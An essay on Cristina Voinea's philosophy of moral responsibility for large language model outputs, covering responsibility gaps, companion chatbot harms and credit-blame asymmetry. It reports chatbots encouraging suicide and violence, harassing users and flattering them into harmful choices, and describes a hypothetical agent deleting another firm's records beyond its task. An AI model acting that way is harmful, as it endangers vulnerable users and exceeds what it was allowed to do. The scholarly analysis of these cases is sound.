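# Cristina Voinea on moral responsibility for the outputs of large language models

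## Can an AI system be responsible for what it writes, and if not, is anyone?

Cristina Voinea is a philosopher and Senior Research Fellow at the Uehiro Oxford Institute, where she works on digital ethics, AI ethics, and moral and political philosophy. She is co-writing a book, under contract, on the ethics of personalising large language models. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that a company trains on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to a prompt. Personalising one means adapting it to a particular person, for instance by training it further on that person's writings.

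An agent is morally responsible for something when it is appropriate to credit or blame them for it. Legal liability is different, since a court can make a company pay for a harm that nobody in the company deserves blame for, and a person can deserve blame for a lie that breaks no law. Most philosophers set two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the agent could have influenced or prevented the outcome. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not meet it. The foreseeability condition requires that the agent could reasonably have anticipated the outcome. A cook who uses a sealed tin that was contaminated at the factory does not meet it. A person can deserve both credit and blame for the same text, such as an otherwise accurate report that contains a slander. Most of what Voinea has published on responsibility concerns blame.

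### Matthias's responsibility gap

The worry that AI might leave nobody to blame goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary machines, whose manufacturers specify what they will do. An operator who runs a machine within its specification accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

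Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the delay costs a good deal of money. By then, the elevator was running on parameters that the manufacturer had not set and could not have predicted. Matthias saw a growing class of such cases, in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. He called this the responsibility gap, and he meant both moral responsibility and legal liability.

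He explained how programmers lose control. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores information in a mass of numerical weights that nobody can read, so people can only test the network and look at its output. If the system also learns while in use, it has to make mistakes to improve, and its designer has to permit them. LLMs are neural networks, so the point about opacity fully applies to them. The point about learning in use applies less cleanly. A company that fixes a model's parameters before release cannot predict every reply, but it does choose which system to release.

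Matthias granted that the elevator's manufacturer might still be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but set this aside as a separate point. It may well be the main point for LLMs. He seems to have moved in that direction, saying in a 2023 interview with The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### The Aristotelian account

Voinea first addressed this question in *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (2021), a paper led by Mihaela Constantinescu of the University of Bucharest and co-written with Radu Uszkai and Constantin Vică. Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues asked what a machine would need in order to be a moral agent. They took their answer from Aristotle, who separated virtues of character, which people acquire by practice, from virtues of intellect. The intellectual virtue most important for action is *phronesis*,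 or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation when no general rule settles it. They argue that an AI system might display the intellectual virtues that come from study, but it cannot have practical wisdom, which takes practice, and it has no appetites or desires from which virtues of character could grow. Without practical wisdom, they conclude, it cannot have ethical virtue either, and so cannot be morally responsible.

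The argument will not persuade a reader who rejects its starting point. As the paper reports, some philosophers would grant a kind of responsibility to a robot that behaves just as a moral person would, whatever its history. But the paper's practical advice holds either way. It is to focus on the people who design AI, who should be training their own judgement now, because those who neglect it will deserve blame for what they later do badly.

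A year later the same four philosophers turned the account into a procedure. Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022), in *Blame It on the AI?*, set out a Moral Responsibility Test, complete with a flowchart and a short piece of code. A morally responsible agent must:

1. "cause an outcome through their own initiated and controlled (in)action" (causation);
2. "act physically and psychologically uncoerced, on their own will and intention" (freedom);
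3. "be knowledgeable of the relevant details regarding the context of (in)action" (knowledge);
4. have the capacity to "morally evaluate the significance of their action and inaction relative to a purpose" (deliberation).

Causation and freedom make something an agent, and knowledge and deliberation make it a moral agent. The order matters because something that cannot act cannot act rightly or wrongly, but the authors complain that debates about AI tend to skip straight to knowledge and deliberation. Responsibility also comes in degrees. A normal adult who generally meets all four conditions may meet one only partly on a given day, and is then less responsible. The authors offer no formula for this and call the conditions rules of thumb.

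They apply the test to artificial moral advisors, hypothetical AI assistants that would give users personalised moral advice. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, Adam must decide whether doctors should treat his father, Zack, who is in a coma and left no instructions. If the doctors do nothing, Zack dies and his organs save three people. If they treat him, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Adam installs an advisor, enters his moral preferences and follows its suggestion.

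The advisor app fails on causation because Adam set the purpose, opened the app and gave the doctors his answer, so it was only an instrument in a chain of events he started. It fails on freedom because its training data and Adam's stated preferences limit what it can suggest. The paper compares it to a voter under threat of death, not one who has merely read a persuasive newspaper article. It fails on knowledge because it has only the details Adam supplies, and no personal history to prompt the questions a human counsellor would ask about Zack. It fails on deliberation because it lacks the experience and practical wisdom needed to weigh moral considerations.

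These four arguments differ in strength. The comparison with the threatened voter is strained, because a threat works against a will that the voter already has, and the authors deny that the app has one. The argument about knowledge depends partly on how the app gathers information, which engineers can change. The conclusion rests mostly on the argument about deliberation, which succeeds only if the 2021 paper's account of practical wisdom is correct.

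### A case at work

The LLMs that people now consult closely resemble Adam's advisor. Suppose an accountant, Irina, notices the same hotel bill twice in her colleague Paul's expense claims. She describes this to an LLM and asks whether she should report him. The LLM recommends reporting suspected fraud at once. She does, and the firm suspends Paul. It then turns out that the firm's expenses software had duplicated the claim. The case is invented, and applying the test to it is an inference from the authors' conditions, not something they have published.

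The LLM fails the causation condition because Irina asked the question and filed the report. It fails the freedom condition because the AI company's training and Irina's prompt shaped the reply, and the system had no intention of its own to act on. It fails the knowledge condition because it had only her description and no information about the software fault. It could list considerations for and against reporting Paul, but according to the paper, it has no experience from which to weigh them.

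Irina meets the causal condition. She also meets the freedom condition, unless someone had threatened her job, and she has the capacity to deliberate. The knowledge condition is harder to judge. The authors hold people to what they could reasonably know in the circumstances, and they follow Aristotle in separating excusable ignorance from ignorance caused by one's own negligence. Irina could have asked Paul, so she is to blame, though less than a colleague who knew about the software fault and reported Paul anyway.

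Someone who acts on an LLM's advice can't offload responsibility onto it, because the LLM meets none of the conditions for taking responsibility. Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021) similarly argue in *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies* that managers should not use artificial advisors to shed responsibility for business decisions. Persuasive advice from an LLM also excuses her no more than persuasive advice from a friend would. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff had participants make a moral decision, gave them advice from an AI or a human, and let them decide again. Advice against their first choice made them much less likely to stick to it, and AI and human advice had comparable effects.

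Consulting the system can even increase her responsibility. Suppose the reply had mentioned that duplicate claims often come from software errors and had suggested speaking to Paul first. If Irina reports him anyway, she deserves more blame than someone who consulted nobody, because she knew more and was better equipped to deliberate. If she follows the suggestion and spares him, she deserves more praise. Constantinescu and colleagues can say this because they do not treat responsibility as a fixed amount. They quote the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who writes that it "is not to be cut up, like a pie". They want people to use such systems as Socratic partners that organise information and ask questions while the user deliberates. In a later paper on design, *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that advice improves people's motivation when it inspires them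 to act morally, but not when it merely tells them what to do.

All this assumes that the advice leaves the user better informed. If the LLM had invented a company rule requiring immediate reports, and Irina had no reason to doubt it, she would know less than before she asked, and the test would lower her responsibility. The machine's failing the test does not guarantee that some human passes it, yet the 2022 paper infers from that failure that humans always bear the responsibility when they rely on the machine's advice. In most advice cases the user does pass, because the user decides what to do. Where the user has a good excuse, someone else would have to pass, and the paper expressly leaves aside how to ascribe responsibility among humans. The later argument for a duty of care on AI companies takes up that question. In a 2026 article whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, Constantinescu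 now argues that AI avatars of real people do open a new kind of gap, the "proxy gap".

### Too few responsible people, or too many?

Guido Löhr, a philosopher at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks chatbots create a responsibility gap that no human can fill. His paper *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* starts from speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as asserting, promising and ordering. Whoever asserts something becomes answerable to the particular hearer for its truth. So if Irina reads in an LLM's reply that company policy requires an immediate report, and no such policy exists, someone would normally owe her an apology or an explanation.

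Most philosophers who write about chatbot speech say that the chatbot is a proxy through which the company or its engineers speak. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions, so a customer who orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa is dealing with Amazon. He rejects it for open-ended conversation with a system that keeps adapting to its user. He imagines a future Alexa that fails to turn the oven on at six. Amazon warned buyers that the product would make mistakes while it learned, and its technicians find no defect and cannot see why it failed. Löhr argues that Amazon is responsible for the product, but that neither Amazon nor anyone else is responsible for most of its individual utterances. The remaining options are to extend the concept of responsibility to some chatbots, which he prefers, or to conclude that chatbots do not speak at all, which would leave people with no words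 for what chatbots do.

To defeat the Aristotelian account, Löhr would have to show that a chatbot's output creates a real commitment, and not only that people have no other vocabulary for describing it. Readers say that a character in a novel made a promise without thinking that anyone is bound by it, and Löhr himself cites a similar account of chatbots. He would then have to show that the concept, once extended to chatbots, is still moral responsibility, so that resenting a chatbot could be fitting. Otherwise Constantinescu and her co-authors can accept his use of the word and keep their conclusion. Extending the concept may also be harmful. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that humanising these systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. Löhr's defence of Amazon also relies heavily on the product still learning after the sale, and a company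 whose model has fixed parameters could not make that argument. But he has found a real omission, because the Moral Responsibility Test can be used to judge whether Irina is to blame for what happened to Paul, but not who, if anyone, owes Irina something for the false sentence she relied on.

Maximilian Kiener, of Hamburg University of Technology, sees the opposite problem. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can ask a person to give reasons for what he or she did. He proposes that people are strictly answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck rather than negligence. The driver cannot decently dismiss the death as having nothing to do with him.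 He owes the family an acknowledgement and an account of what happened, even if he can only tell them that he took care and that it was beyond his control.

Kiener then argues that many people meet these two conditions when AI does harm. A partial contribution is enough for causation, so engineers, testers, regulators, interface designers and users can all qualify, and each has duties of care that go with the role. Someone whose backup system never came into play does not qualify. This abundance of responsible people creates a practical dilemma, because nobody can hold all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. In Paul's case, Irina and many of those who built and tested the LLM might owe him an answer, depending on whether wrongful accusation is a type of harm that LLM developers must guard against. The relevant harms are fairly obvious for cars, but a general-purpose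 LLM can contribute to almost any harm that words can do, so applying Kiener's condition requires a list of the harms developers must guard against.

Kiener agrees that machines are not responsible, and he quotes the same line of Zimmerman's about the pie. The disagreement is over the lorry driver, who could not have foreseen the accident. The driver fails the knowledge condition, so the Aristotelian test excuses him, whereas Kiener holds him responsible. The two views are slightly closer than this suggests, because Constantinescu and colleagues read Aristotle as excusing people who do harm through ignorance only if they regret it once they find out. To refute the test, Kiener would have to show that answering for harm without being at fault is moral responsibility in the same sense, and not a duty of decency that follows an accident. He offers an inference to the best explanation, which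 he says is not conclusive. He also argues, as a fallback, that a responsibility gap requires a need for responsibility as well as a lack of it, and that a fair system of answerability might remove the need for blame. Even if that worked, it would make the test less important without making it false. Kiener also allows blame wherever an inquiry uncovers fault, and finding fault requires establishing what people controlled and what they could have known, which is most of what the test covers.

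### Systems that act as well as advise

Both Aristotelian papers predate the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks, operate other software and choose intermediate steps that no person approves. If Irina had told such an agent to sort out the duplicate claim and it had sent the fraud report itself, the authors' point that users always decide whether to act on advice would no longer apply. Their claim that the system depends completely on what the user tells it would also fail, since an agent with access to the expenses records could have checked them itself.

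The rest of their case against machine responsibility still stands. Irina set the purpose, people chose the system's objectives in training, and on the Aristotelian view the system has no life from which it could gain practical wisdom. None of this changes as agents work longer without supervision, so the machine still does not qualify as responsible. The authors extend their conclusion to autonomous artificial agents, against the philosopher Christian List, who regards AI systems that need little human input as new loci of agency. Another member of the team, writing for SEFI, the European Society for Engineering Education, argued that AI systems cannot be made accountable however complex their networks or explainable their processes become.

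The agent's greater autonomy matters more when the test is applied to Irina. She started the agent's work but did not control it, and she may have had no reason to expect an accusation of fraud. She therefore deserves less blame than when she read the advice and filed the report herself, and the machine deserves none. She is in a similar position to the person who switched on Matthias's elevator. The AI company has less of an excuse than the elevator's manufacturer, because it knew it was releasing a system that acts without asking for approval and could have made the system ask first.

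## When a chatbot's words lead to harm, how is blame divided between the company and the user?

Irina acted on a single piece of advice, but people who use companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, may talk to them every day for months, and some come to harm. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Voinea and Register, writing with Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Julian Savulescu and Brian Earp, ask who is to blame. They begin with three cases. A Belgian man died by suicide after a chatbot called Eliza encouraged him to. A teenager, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Another man set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with encouragement from his AI companion.

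They argue that an AI company can be morally responsible for harms like these even if nobody there intended them or could have predicted the chatbot's exact words. In the abstract, they say companies are responsible whenever chatbot use leads to harm, but their argument supports only the weaker claim.

### Chatbots as fiction

Voinea and her co-authors draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton to explain why people can be so moved by a character they know to be a computer program. Walton held that people engage with fiction much as children play make-believe. When a child pretends that a cup is a stethoscope, the cup is a prop, an object that guides what the players imagine. A novel is also a prop. Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* makes it true in the story that Prince Myshkin has epilepsy, and a reader who denies this has stopped playing along. Someone watching a horror film about snakes feels something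 very like fear without believing there are snakes in the cinema. Walton called such feelings quasi-emotions.

The philosopher Fintan Mallory applied this idea to chatbots in 2023. He argues that the chatbot's text is the prop, which users treat as meaningful speech within the game, although taken literally it means nothing. Voinea and colleagues adopt this view because it explains users' attachment without implying that they are deluded. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. She said she didn't believe Leo was real, but that "the effects that he has on my life are real". Unlike readers of Dostoevsky, who can't change Myshkin, Ayrin helped create her character. She chose Leo's temperament and typed in her fantasies, and the chatbot's replies added new details, including two other lovers.

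The authors compare the three media on four points that bear on responsibility:

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's control | Complete until publication, then almost none | Sets the rules and can patch the game later | Sets the starting personality and limits, and can change both later |
| The fiction | Static | Partly fixed, partly shaped by play | Changes with every exchange |
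| The user's part | Passive | Active within the rules | Active, as co-writer |
| The experience | Episodic | Episodic or continuous | Continuous, at any hour |

Goethe chose every word of *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, the 1774 novel linked to a rise in suicides among young men, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote Leo's lines. Voinea and her co-authors deny that this control over content makes Goethe more to blame than the AI company. Once the book was out, he could do nothing except publish a revised edition, and he had little way of knowing how any reader was responding to it. An AI company can find out how its users are responding and change the product.

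### The duty of care

Voinea and her co-authors rely on what they call a minimal account of responsibility, which draws on the Aristotelian account described above. On this account, everyone has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. Someone is to blame for a harm if they could have anticipated it and taken steps to reduce the risk but didn't. The duty is *pro tanto*, meaning that weightier considerations can override it.

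Novelists meet this duty by taking basic care while they write, and perhaps by adding a content warning. Game developers owe more because they can watch how people play. Riot Games, for instance, analysed behaviour in *League of Legends* to identify abusive players and intervene automatically. AI companies owe the most. They have records of conversations, so they can discover that a chatbot tends to encourage self-harm when users mention suicidal thoughts, even if they can't say which user will be next. They can also foresee some risks from the design alone, such as users growing attached to a chatbot built to seem affectionate. Companies therefore meet the foreseeability condition for whole categories of harm, and they meet the control condition because they can add safeguards or change the chatbot's personality at any time after release.

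The paper's example is Replika, a companion app whose chatbots were sexually harassing users. When the company noticed, it updated them to reduce erotic role-play. The paper covers this in one sentence, but the case shows how the two conditions work together. Early on, the company might have had an excuse, unless a prudent developer would have expected harassment from a chatbot capable of erotic role-play. Once there was a pattern, the company could foresee more harassment without knowing which user would be next, and the update showed that it could act. On the paper's principles, the company is to blame for any harassment between the time it should have noticed and the time it changed the product. The update also distressed many users who had valued the role-play and found their companions suddenly cold, and Replika soon restored the feature for longer-standing customers. A company's duty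 of care therefore has to cover how it changes a chatbot as well as whether it does.

The design of companion chatbots adds to the company's share of blame. The authors call these chatbots "leaky" fiction because their design weakens the barrier between the story and real life. A message like "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" draws on the obligations people feel towards friends. Chatbots also flatter users, remember details from earlier conversations and keep up a consistent persona. Chapters in a novel and loading screens in a game remind people that they are in a fiction, but a chatbot usually appears in a window like the one people use to message each other. The authors presume that companies choose these features because attached users keep coming back, but they don't document this for any particular company. They still expect most users to keep fiction and reality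 apart. Children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles are less able to do so, and a company that has made it harder for them can't excuse itself by saying they should have known better.

### What companies should do

The authors want companies to remind users regularly that the character is fictional, show them how long they spend talking to it, and restrict use by minors and other vulnerable people. They also suggest limiting first-person language, memory and personalisation where these encourage dependence. Before release, developers should try to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming) and build tools that detect signs of suicidal thinking and interrupt the conversation. After release, they should keep monitoring, fix recurring problems and let outsiders audit the system. If grave harms continue despite these measures, the company may have to limit the chatbot to tightly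 controlled settings or withdraw it, depending on whether the benefits justify the remaining risk and whether safer alternatives exist.

The reminders are probably the weakest of these measures. The paper's example is Character.AI's notice that "everything Characters say is made up". Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2024 that this notice also appeared above Sewell Setzer's conversations.

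### Does the argument need the fiction?

The theory of make-believe fits Ayrin better than it fits the people the authors worry about most. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a study of how users feel about their AI companions, describes a user, Chloe, who felt guilty about pushing her companion's boundaries in a sexual exchange. Walton could call this quasi-guilt, since players also feel bad about betraying a character in a game. But Chloe couldn't tell whether she had run into her companion's wishes or the app's content rules, and someone who was only pretending would hardly be puzzled by that. The less clearly a user separates the fiction from reality, the less they are playing make-believe.

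Many dangerous conversations involve no pretence. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven scenarios. In one scenario, the manipulative reply praised a user for stopping their medication. A participant said this reply would make them feel "warm-hearted", but felt deceived after seeing the more responsible version.

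Neither problem defeats the argument, because the duty of care doesn't depend on users pretending. A company can foresee that a chatbot trained to please will sometimes praise bad medical decisions, and it can correct this. Make-believe helps explain why companion chatbots affect people who know they are talking to a machine. The case against the company rests on monitoring, updates and design, so it applies equally to the LLM that advised Irina.

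### Objections on the company's behalf

A company might object that Ayrin co-wrote Leo. Voinea and colleagues reply that the company can still foresee the kinds of harm that follow, because users contribute inside a product whose design encourages attachment. This is convincing when a chatbot flatters a lonely user into dependence, but less so when a user works to defeat the safeguards. Chloe and her companion, for example, developed a poetic language that let them have erotic exchanges without setting off the app's warnings. A company that blocks a topic has taken a reasonable step, at least until it learns that many users are getting around the block.

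A company that knows some of its users will be suicidal should take precautions that protect everybody, such as training the chatbot not to encourage self-harm, even if it can't tell which users are at risk. Similarly, someone who leaves the gate to a swimming pool open doesn't need to know which child will wander in to be at fault. But the company is to blame for failing to step in on a particular evening only if it could have recognised the danger in that conversation, and the authors concede in a footnote that monitoring tools often struggle with sarcasm, idiom and context. Their argument therefore gives stronger support for blaming companies for missing safeguards than for failing to intervene.

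Better monitoring would narrow that gap, but companies would have to examine people's most intimate conversations even more closely. The authors recommend real-time monitoring for signs of distress but don't address this privacy concern. They could put more weight on remedies that involve no surveillance, such as making chatbots less flattering, or propose that software display crisis information without passing the conversation to staff.

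The emphasis on monitoring also has an awkward consequence for companies that publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. These companies can't see the resulting conversations or recall the model, which puts them in much the same position as Goethe. On the authors' principles, nearly all of such a company's duty of care would apply to the decision to publish, because the company knew it was giving up the power to correct its mistakes.

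### The user's own share

The paper doesn't specify how much blame remains with the user. The answer probably depends on who gets hurt. If the man who planned to kill the Queen was capable of weighing what he was doing, he can be fully to blame, and the company can also be to blame for a chatbot that encouraged him. On the Aristotelian account, blaming one more doesn't mean blaming the other less. When users harm themselves, there is little point in working out how much blame they deserve. It is more useful to ask whether their choices excuse the company, and a distressed teenager's choices hardly do.

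*Closing the Responsibility Gap*, a 2025 paper, proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should depend on who had a certain kind of prior control and who expected to benefit personally. For companion chatbots, this rule would place most of the responsibility on the company, which designs the product and profits from users' attachment. But users also expect to benefit, from comfort or entertainment, and some want the features that put them at risk. In a study by Shi and colleagues, participants preferred a reply they had recognised as manipulative to the neutral one in 57 of 310 cases, and in 8 of 25 when the manipulation was flattery. An adult who knowingly chooses a flattering chatbot bears some responsibility, but the company still has to consider users who can't tell that the chatbot is flattering them.

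### Who in the company is to blame?

Voinea and colleagues treat an AI company as a single agent that can be prudent or careless. This is in tension with the 2021 argument that an AI system can't be responsible because it lacks practical wisdom. A company also has no life of its own from which to gain practical wisdom, although its employees do.

In *Responsibility Gaps, LLMs & Organisations* (2025), Mihaela Constantinescu and the business ethicist Muel Kaptein argue that, within organisations, LLMs worsen the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. They propose tracing responsibility through many agents, at many levels, and the interactions between them.

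Suppose a companion chatbot makes its users dependent on it. One team trained it to be agreeable, an executive set targets for daily use, a safety researcher raised the problem once and then dropped it, and another firm supplied the underlying model. The duty of care can be used to show that the company failed its users. Deciding whether to blame the executive or the researcher requires asking what each knew and could have changed, as Constantinescu and Kaptein recommend. The company and some of its staff can both be to blame, and blaming the company shouldn't become a way of excusing all of its staff.

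### How people divide the blame

Shi and colleagues also asked participants who was responsible for the manipulative replies. When the chatbot claimed false authority, 22 named the company, 8 the LLM and 2 the user. When it hid its reasoning, 13 named the LLM, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six people held the user responsible for being taken in by flattery. One participant thought disclaimers left the company "in a grey area", which suggests a disclaimer can reduce a company's blame without making anyone safer.

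Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) published a larger experiment in November 2026. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree to act as mock jurors, and each judged two of four cases:

- a scammer plays a cloned voice to convince a man that his wife has been kidnapped;
- a man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI diet plan, adds a fast that a friend suggested, and ends up in hospital;
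- an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers;
- an AI system told to fix a restaurant's slow website deletes another business's records.

The jurors divided 100% of the legal fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

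In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one case. Suppose a juror first gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. If all the system's fault then moved to the company, the company's share would rise to 55%. But in 71 of the 97 judgements that had faulted the AI system (73%), at least part of that fault moved to the victim or the user. This count includes jurors who merely scaled up the three remaining shares in proportion. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found that extra fault moved to the victim, the user or both in 26 of 95 judgements (27%). Some jurors moved all of it to the company, and one wrote that if a machine can't be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

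On average, the jurors ended up giving 64% of the fault to the man who ignored the diet warning and 41% to the business owner who lost the records. These averages are weak evidence of how people would judge AI companies in general, because the researchers wrote each case with a particular division of fault in mind. In the diet case, for example, the AI company did nothing to cause the injury.

The researchers then explained to some jurors how their percentages would affect compensation, including rules under which a small change could decide whether the victim got anything. Few jurors took advantage of this, with 10 of 258 judgements crossing the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest making careless AI companies and careless users jointly and severally liable, so that victims could collect all the compensation they are due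 from either one. This would help when jurors shift fault to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim.

In all four cases the user and the victim were different people, and none involved a companion chatbot, so it is unclear how jurors would treat someone harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot. They might be harsher, since some jurors shifted the machine's fault onto victims who had never used it. The percentages are also a poor guide to moral blame. They must add up to 100%, so taking away the AI system's share increases someone else's. On the Aristotelian account, the AI system was never blameworthy, so removing it should leave everyone else exactly as blameworthy as before.

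### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Voinea and colleagues also focus on design when they assign moral blame. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided who was at fault.

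Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 after the death of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. This argument is a legal version of the objection that users write half the conversation. Under the duty of care, misuse excuses a company only if it took reasonable steps against the kinds of misuse it could foresee, and any company with millions of young users can foresee that some will turn to its chatbot in distress.

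People harmed by AI products in the European Union may soon be able to get compensation more easily. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, the EU's rules on defective products will apply strict liability to AI products released from December 9, 2026, so claimants won't have to prove negligence. No American jurisdiction has such a rule for AI. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective chatbot even if it took every precaution that a prudent company would have taken. On Voinea and colleagues' account, such a company would not be to blame.

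## Does a person who writes with an LLM deserve credit as well as blame?

Suppose Marta runs a neighbourhood newsletter. She asks an LLM for 600 words on how to appeal against a parking fine, skims the reply and publishes it, and the guide saves her readers a good deal of money. A week later she does the same with 600 words on the owner of a local café. The article falsely says that he has a conviction for tax fraud, and he loses customers. Marta put equally little effort and care into both articles, but most people would blame her for the café article much more readily than they would praise her for the parking guide.

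Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that people who write with an LLM can deserve blame for bad outputs more readily than credit for good ones. Voinea did not co-write that paper, but three of its authors, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu, later wrote *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* with her.

### Why the standards differ

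The argument starts from traditional theories of blame, which hold that people can be to blame for an unintended harm if they caused it through recklessness or negligence. Deserving credit for something good takes some effort, talent or sacrifice. Marta's carelessness is therefore enough to make her blameworthy for the café article. Typing one sentence took almost no effort or talent, so she deserves little credit for the parking guide, though perhaps a bit for noticing that her readers needed one.

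The same would be true if she had copied both articles from a stranger's website. But LLMs put people in her position more often, because producing a useful guide used to take work. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to lead to "achievement gaps", in which AI produces good and useful results that no human can claim as an achievement.

The asymmetry is widest for careless users and narrows as they take more care, since checking facts protects them from blame and also deserves some credit. If Marta had checked the café article against court records and the records were wrong, she would have a good excuse. A user who spends a week testing and rewriting a draft can earn substantial credit. The AI company may also be to blame under the duty of care described above.

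### What Voinea's own papers imply

Voinea's published work supports the half of the argument about blame. Under the 2022 Moral Responsibility Test, users can't shift responsibility onto a system that meets none of the test's conditions, and negligent ignorance is no excuse. Marta didn't know that the conviction was invented, but she could have found out. The duty of care also supports blaming her, because it applies to everyone, not only companies, and a prudent person could foresee that an LLM might make up something damaging about a real café owner.

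Voinea's work leaves the question of credit open. The duty of care concerns only harm. The 2022 paper allows that consulting an AI can make someone more praiseworthy as well as more blameworthy, but it discusses a person who takes advice and then decides well. It doesn't address how much credit someone deserves for text that a machine composed.

The test's conditions do suggest an answer, although Voinea and her co-authors haven't published this inference. Marta barely read the parking guide, so she didn't know what was good about it and hadn't deliberated over any of it. She was just as ignorant about the café article, but that ignorance was negligent, so it doesn't excuse her. No matching rule gives people credit for good things they were too careless to notice. The test therefore produces much the same asymmetry between credit and blame without mentioning effort. Voinea and her co-authors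 also deny that responsibility is a fixed amount to be shared out, so Marta loses credit because she did so little, not because some of it goes to the LLM.

### What people in four countries thought

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public judges users in this way. Between July and September 2023 they surveyed 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one version of a story about Robin, who skims a blog post and then publishes it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post by hand using information from the internet, generated it with a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, or generated it with a personalised LLM trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or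 blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance. They expected Robin to get more credit for using a personalised LLM than a standard one, and the type of LLM to make little difference to blame. The table gives the differences in average ratings, with asterisks marking those that were statistically significant.

| Difference in points | UK | US | China | Singapore |
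|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: standard LLM compared with no LLM | −18.5* | −24.7* | −11.8* | no data |
| Credit: personalised LLM compared with no LLM | −4.2 | −7.2 | −6.7 | no data |
| Credit: personalised LLM compared with standard LLM | +14.3* | +17.6* | +5.1 | +17.6* |
| Blame: standard LLM compared with no LLM | +11.4* | +5.5 | −3.1 | no data |
| Blame: personalised LLM compared with no LLM | +13.2* | +2.7 | +2.2 | no data |
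| Blame: personalised LLM compared with standard LLM | +1.8 | −2.7 | +5.3* | +3.7 |

Participants gave Robin much less credit when Robin used a standard LLM, and personalisation restored most of that credit in the UK and the US. The gain from personalisation was 0.58 standard deviations in the UK and 0.68 in both the US and Singapore, which psychologists usually call medium-sized effects. In China it was 0.26, too small to distinguish from chance. Chinese participants also blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalised LLM, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for their experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology.

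British participants blamed Robin more for using either kind of LLM than for writing by hand, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers speculate that some people traced the disinformation to faults in Robin's earlier work. That can't explain the extra blame for using the standard LLM, which hadn't been trained on that work.

The best evidence for the asymmetry is that using a standard LLM lowered credit in all three countries with a comparison group and did not significantly lower blame in any of them. Singapore has no usable comparison group because a programming error showed its no-LLM groups information about LLMs. Participants also gave more blame than credit overall, but they did so even when Robin used no AI, and Earp and colleagues warn against comparing ratings from two different scales. They report that Robin got about as much credit with a personalised LLM as with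 none. However, the average was 4 to 7 points lower in each of the three countries, so a personalised LLM may reduce credit by an amount too small for these samples to detect. In the UK, the researchers excluded 30% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

The ratings are good evidence of how readers will treat someone who admits to using an LLM, or at least of how they would have in 2023, but they don't settle what Robin deserves, because people can be wrong about that. The British participants blamed Robin more for disinformation from an LLM than for equally harmful disinformation that Robin had written and skimmed just as carelessly. Unless relying on an LLM is itself careless, it is hard to see what would justify the extra blame.

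### Does past effort count?

Participants who gave Robin more credit for using the personalised LLM often mentioned the training data. One said, "It's Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on". A concert pianist may play a difficult piece with little effort, and audiences still give her credit because years of practice made it easy. Perhaps Robin likewise deserves credit for text produced with little effort, because years of Robin's writing made that possible.

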